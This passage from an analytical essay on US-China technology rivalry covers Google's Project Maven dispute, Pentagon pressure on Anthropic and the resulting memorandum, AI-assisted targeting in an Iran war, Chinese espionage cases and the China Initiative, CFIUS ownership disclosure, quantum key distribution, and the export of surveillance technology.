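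The inconsistency also lay with Google's executives rather than the protesters. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness and ethical review after the search engine came to light. Those who opposed Maven wanted Google to stay out of "the business of war" and worried that people around the world would stop trusting it with their data if it worked for one country's military. Google had assured them that the software was for non-offensive uses, and they replied that Google could not control what the military did with it after delivery. They were right to doubt the assurance, because Maven later grew from a tool for analysing video into a system for finding and managing targets.

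Luttwak replied that the Defense Department protects the territory Google sits on, so Google owes the department help. That is a good reason for Google to pay taxes and obey the law, but a weaker reason for engineers who joined a search company to have to work on drone surveillance, particularly when the government could hire someone else. A better argument for staying in Maven would have been that bad image analysis can kill civilians and Google was likely to do the job well. The protest did not stop Maven and may have changed only who built it, but the employees could still reasonably refuse to take part.

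### Punishing a company that refuses

When Carson asked how to punish Google, Luttwak suggested that the Commerce Department start requiring licences from the company and then refuse them. He also suggested that the government favour Microsoft's Edge browser. These steps have nothing to do with drone footage and would use the government's general power over business against a company that had lawfully declined to renew a contract. American companies' freedom to decline government contracts is one difference between the United States and China, where the law obliges companies to help the intelligence services.

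Google returned to military work without any such punishment, apparently because of competition from rivals and a change in the political mood. In February 2025 it removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. That December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff.

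The government did eventually punish an AI company, but it was Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic was already working with the Pentagon, which wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The company refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026 unprecedented. The measures, which included declaring the company a risk to the military supply chain, led to a court battle.

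President Trump then turned the approach into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. This contract rule is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations.

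This is closer to what Luttwak wanted than anything that happened to Google, but the threat works only on companies that want government business. In 2018, Google was trying to get out of a contract, and ending it early would have given the protesters what they asked for. The rule may also discourage companies with some reservations from taking military work. The government has reason to worry, since a commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier may switch off in the middle of a war. It could address this by settling the permitted uses before it buys, without punishing a supplier that refuses.

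### Maven in the Iran war

Maven became central to American targeting in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system, now run by the software company Palantir, reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This supports Luttwak's claim that adding AI to existing forces could make them much more powerful.

One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time.

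It is too early to blame the software. But if the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the mistake was in identifying the building, which Luttwak's example treated as the easy part. A faster system only makes such a mistake sooner and leaves people less time to notice it.

Under Directive 3000.09, a system like Maven is not an autonomous weapon if a person approves each target, however much of the work before that approval it does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should itself be treated as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Trump's memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and review it every year, but did not mention this gap.

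International rules are further off. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

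## Espionage, company purchases, quantum research and surveillance

Luttwak's complaint about Google was partly about its employees. In the same War on the Rocks interview, he said that 500 of them had signed a petition to keep the censored search engine going and that many of them were Chinese citizens. Moments later he described all 500 as Chinese citizens. Signing a petition for an employer's project is hardly evidence of spying. He then made the more serious claim that China was stealing American technology on a huge scale and that Americans were too afraid of seeming prejudiced to look closely at the people taking it.

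### The atomic spies

Luttwak compared this with Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By 1960, he said, educated Americans thought the hunt for communists had been hysterical. But after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russians revealed that their spies had taken the design of the fission bomb, the concept of the hydrogen bomb and the gaseous diffusion method of enriching uranium. He said American suspicion had been "much too low", and he thought it was too low again.

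Luttwak was right that some important spies escaped. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb secrets to the Soviets and never faced charges. But Hall was born in New York, and Klaus Fuchs, who probably gave away more than anyone, was a German refugee on the British team. Extra checks on Russian-born scientists would have missed both men. Luttwak himself said that communist sympathisers had handed over the secrets. The comparison is a good argument for watching people who have access to secrets, but not for using birthplace to decide whom to watch.

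Luttwak wanted Chinese students, Chinese nationals and American citizens born in China to be "properly scrutinized", but he did not want them all expelled. He said that "every single case" of attempted recruitment by China's Ministry of State Security "involves China-born people".

### What the cases showed

The claim was already wrong when the interview came out, because a jury had convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of espionage eight months earlier, in June 2018. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage* describes how he met a man in Shanghai he believed was a Chinese intelligence officer, accepted a phone for secret messages, and scanned eight classified documents at a FedEx shop in Virginia. One document he had prepared to send could have identified people who had secretly helped the United States.

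That same month, the FBI arrested Ron Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer who had allegedly received at least $800,000 from China, on his way to a flight there. Hansen first visited China in 1981, according to WRAL's *U.S. Army Veteran Tried to Spy for China, Officials Say*, so he was not born there, and nothing in the public record suggests that Mallory was either. Hansen had been charged but not convicted when Luttwak spoke. He pleaded guilty a month later and admitted that Chinese intelligence agents had targeted him in 2014, FedSmith (2019) reported. Earlier, in 2010, Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, admitted taking $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA.

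The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* counts three Americans convicted of espionage offences for China in just over a year. The third, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, was born in Hong Kong. All three had worked in American intelligence, and an FBI official said after Mallory's trial that foreign agents were targeting former security clearance holders. Former clearance holders are a far smaller and more relevant group to watch than everyone born in China.

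Luttwak's argument was stronger on the theft of commercial secrets, where many defendants do have family or professional ties to China. The buyers are Chinese companies, which often recruit through people they know. But his example didn't fit this pattern. He cited the theft of memory-chip designs from Micron, an American company, for the benefit of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese one. The engineers whom prosecutors charged were Taiwanese. Their employer, a Taiwanese chipmaker, pleaded guilty in 2020, and a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

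A later case was much closer to what he feared. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly involved with Chinese technology firms. Ding had copied more than 1,000 files to a personal account over about a year. Google could have checked for such copying by employees of any nationality.

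### The China Initiative

Luttwak called the American response "very feeble", but the Justice Department had begun the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage and technology theft, on 1 November 2018 (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). Besides spies and hackers, the campaign came to cover academics accused of hiding Chinese ties in research grant applications. Several of the cases against academics collapsed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, but he told Bloomberg that he would "never be the same Gang Chen again".

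MIT Technology Review counted about 150 defendants by the end of 2021. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Investigators who look mainly at one group will mainly find suspects there, so the 90% figure doesn't show that people of Chinese heritage are more likely to steal. The low conviction rate doesn't necessarily mean the cases were weak, because some defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts.

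The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Olsen (2022), who headed its national security division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions and that China's government was a greater threat than any other. But he also said that grouping the cases under China's name had frightened scientists and created a "harmful perception" that the department held people with Chinese ties to a different standard. Olsen kept the espionage prosecutions going and put grant cases under closer supervision.

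This seems about right. Mallory and Ding did harm or tried to, and an investigator should be free to follow evidence about a Chinese-born suspect. But Luttwak wanted to treat birth in China as a reason for suspicion in itself. That would waste investigators' time on many innocent people and make those people less willing to report an approach from Chinese intelligence.

It could also harm AI research in particular, because a large share of the leading researchers in American laboratories grew up in China. Luttwak considered only the expertise flowing to China. He complained that Microsoft's research centre in Beijing had trained many of China's best AI people, and said he didn't recall the United States running a pilot school in Moscow. The centre did train them, but it also benefited the United States in a way that a pilot school in Moscow would not have. In 2015 four of its researchers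 published ResNet, a design for image-recognition systems that laboratories everywhere adopted, and its lead author soon moved to Facebook in California.

Luttwak thought hacking was "trivial" compared with all this, because China already had people inside the computer systems at MIT. Insiders can reach things that hackers can't, but Olsen described a Chinese campaign through Microsoft's email servers that hit thousands of victims, more than any spy could have visited.

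### Who owns the buyer?

Hart worried more about companies than about people. She said in the War on the Rocks interview that Chinese state funds were buying American firms for technology that China could not yet make, and that CFIUS often could not tell who the buyer was. She had heard of state conglomerates with 25 to 30 layers of shell companies between the owner and the firm making the purchase. The last layer might be in the Virgin Islands or be an American company.

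She proposes a remedy in *Limit, Leverage, and Compete*, a Center for American Progress report she co-wrote in April 2019. Every investor from a non-market economy would have to declare its owners, its sources of money and its political ties, such as a Communist Party cell inside the firm. The ownership and funding details would go back five years, much as a Chinese visa applicant lists five years of jobs. CFIUS could block or reverse a purchase if the buyer had lied. The report recommends this over relying on a list of sensitive industries, because technology changes faster than the list. It also warns against describing the challenge from China in racial terms, which makes it a useful alternative to Luttwak's approach.

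In the report's main example, American regulators stopped a subsidiary of China Orient, which belongs to China's Ministry of Finance, from buying a satellite. Other subsidiaries then invested in Global IP, an American start-up, which ordered a satellite from Boeing. The report says that China Orient took over the technology and probably passed it to the Chinese military. That looks too strong, since Boeing cancelled the order in December 2018 and never delivered the satellite. The example still shows why declarations by Chinese firms would not be enough, because the buyer was American. The report therefore recommended that American companies also disclose funding from such firms.

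A company willing to hide behind 30 shell companies may also be willing to lie on a form. Hart's scheme partly deals with this by making the lie a reason to undo the deal, but officials would still have to detect it. She pointed out that anyone could look up most Chinese companies on public websites in China. Since then, some of the main Chinese databases have restricted foreign users, which makes checking harder.

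Later evidence supports her claim about concealment. According to Fortune (2025), AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, found that Chinese state lenders had put $200 billion into American businesses over 25 years, often through shell companies in places such as the Cayman Islands and Delaware. The Independent reported that much of the money helped Chinese companies buy stakes in American firms, including makers of robots and semiconductors. But the total is a poor measure of the danger. Many of the loans were ordinary corporate lending that gave China no stake or control, according to Egypt Independent, which also notes that sensitive purchases have become harder as American scrutiny has tightened.

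The same research found that Chinese buyers were turning to rich countries with weaker checks. In the first War on the Rocks interview, Cheng had welcomed a partial solution, the moves by Germany and France to set up their own versions of CFIUS. The United States has meanwhile weakened its own disclosure rules. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States, including Delaware shell companies.

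### Limit, leverage and compete

Disclosure belongs to the first part of Hart's strategy, which is to limit China's ability to exploit American openness. "Leverage" means getting China to do more on problems that both countries want solved, such as climate change, disaster relief and disease. "Compete" mostly means spending money at home, on debt-free undergraduate education, better job training, new infrastructure and a "moon-shot" increase in research. According to the report, China raised its research spending from under 1% of its economy in 2000 to 2.1% in 2017, while the American figure rose only from 2.6% to 2.78%. For AI, the report also proposes common principles among democracies, so that China doesn't set the technical standards for tools such as facial recognition.

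Hart's best argument for this was that it would be useful whatever Xi did. Unlike a tariff, which is worthwhile only if China gives way, better universities are worth having even if China stagnates. She also argued that private firms won't pay for a technology before it has a clear market, and cited shale gas, which drew on government research. That is a fair case for public money, though it doesn't establish which technologies a government should choose.

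She tried some of this at the State Department, where she worked on China policy for nearly four years from 2021. In a Hoover Institution podcast with Economy, she described helping Lithuania after China cut off its trade in a dispute over Taiwan. The US export bank offered $600 million in credit, twice what China had cancelled, and Lithuania's farm exports to the United States rose by 19%. She also worked with a fund created by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. The fund provided $100 million a year for both chip supply chains and 5G security abroad, which she called "a bit sad".

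Economy, who had worked at the Commerce Department, said that "the science part never got funded". This was a little harsh, because the act did pay for chip research, but Congress funded wider research well below the levels it had authorised. The United States built the factories but neglected much of the research that Hart's report had called for. In 2025 she told The Wire China that China was "poised to eat our lunch" in robotics, AI and biotechnology. She thought it was a mistake to assume that China only steals.

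### Quantum keys and quantum computers

Hart cited quantum computing as a "stunning example" of Chinese progress, but she described a communications network used by some Chinese banks. The network relies on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys rather than a form of computing.

In the standard method, the sender transmits single particles of light, preparing each in one of two ways at random. The receiver measures each particle in one of two ways, also chosen at random. Afterwards they openly compare their choices, but not the results, and form the key from the results where their choices matched. An eavesdropper has to measure the particles without knowing how the sender prepared them, and measuring them the wrong way disturbs them. If the two sides compare a sample of their results and find too many errors, they throw the key away. Otherwise they use it to encrypt messages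 over an ordinary line.

A quantum computer uses quantum states to do calculations. A large enough one could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so it is closer to a threat than a defence. The confusion between quantum computers and quantum key networks weakens Hart's case against a quantum cut-off, which rested partly on her remark that Americans were "not actually building that stuff". The remark was roughly true of key networks, although the Pentagon had funded an experimental one around Boston in the early 2000s. But Google and IBM were among the leaders in quantum computers. In 2024 the United States put export controls on quantum computers and some of their components.

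China still leads in quantum key distribution. Its network has more than 10,000 kilometres of fibre reaching about 80 cities, and in 2025 Chinese scientists reported sharing a key with South Africa by satellite. But long fibre routes pass through relay stations that handle the key in readable form, so anyone who controls a station can copy it. The method also doesn't prove who is at the other end. The United States may have made the better choice. Its National Security Agency advises against using key distribution to protect government secrets and prefers new mathematical codes that run on existing equipment and are designed to resist quantum computers. The United States published its first standards for those codes in 2024.

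Quantum computers remain experimental in 2026. Google showed in late 2024 that it could reduce errors by adding more quantum bits, an important step towards a useful machine. A Chinese team later reported a similar result. A Google researcher estimated in 2025 that breaking a common type of encryption key would take nearly a million quantum bits, far more than any publicly known machine has.

### Surveillance for sale

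Ratner thought a world led by China would have more facial recognition and more of the "surveillance state". In the War on the Rocks interview, he said China was already building this "dystopian future" at home and starting to export it. He expected it to become common in some but not all parts of the world.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. He also found that about half of the advanced democracies used such systems, so buying cameras from China is not in itself a sign of dictatorship. In 2023, however, the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than others to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. Their purchases of American AI showed no such bias. This fits Ratner's warning, but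 the study can't show that the cameras caused repression. Unrest may lead governments both to buy cameras and to become more repressive.

Buyers of surveillance systems often have ordinary reasons, such as fighting crime. Uganda bought a $126 million camera network from Huawei after a series of murders. In 2020 the police used it to track down people who had joined protests over the arrest of an opposition candidate, and the government didn't need China to persuade it to do that.

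Companies outside China also sell surveillance technology. Israel's NSO Group has sold governments Pegasus, software that takes over a target's phone, and buyers have used it against journalists and dissidents. Pakistan first filtered its internet with equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine, then replaced it with a system from China's Geedge Networks, according to a 2025 Amnesty International investigation. The Chinese system included American and French components. If China stopped exporting, Pakistan would probably look for another supplier, although it might pay more for a less complete system. Economy's idea of offering countries a better alternative would work only if their governments wanted one.

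### A divided internet and threats to satellites

Geedge's sales are also good evidence for Cheng's warning that China wanted to "balkanize" global communications. He said China believed that only states should decide what is allowed online, and that it might press other countries to remove material it disliked. Leaked company documents show Geedge selling filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar as well as Pakistan. But other countries have also helped divide the internet. Russia passed a law for a separable national network in 2019, and the United States passed one in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. America's reasons were different, but it too now treats the owner's nationality as grounds for keeping a service out.

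Cheng's other concern was space, on which modern economies depend for navigation and timing. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. Cheng also said that China was moving towards claiming control of the space above its territory, which would stop other countries' satellites from freely passing over and taking pictures. This is less convincing, because China has signed the treaty that bars countries from claiming outer space, and it would lose a great deal from a ban on flying over now that it has hundreds of satellites watching other countries.

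The evidence for a threat to satellites is stronger. China has kept developing weapons against them, and American commanders have described Chinese satellites practising close manoeuvres around one another. China last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2007, and the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own since then. The United States promised in 2022 to stop such tests, but China has made no such promise.
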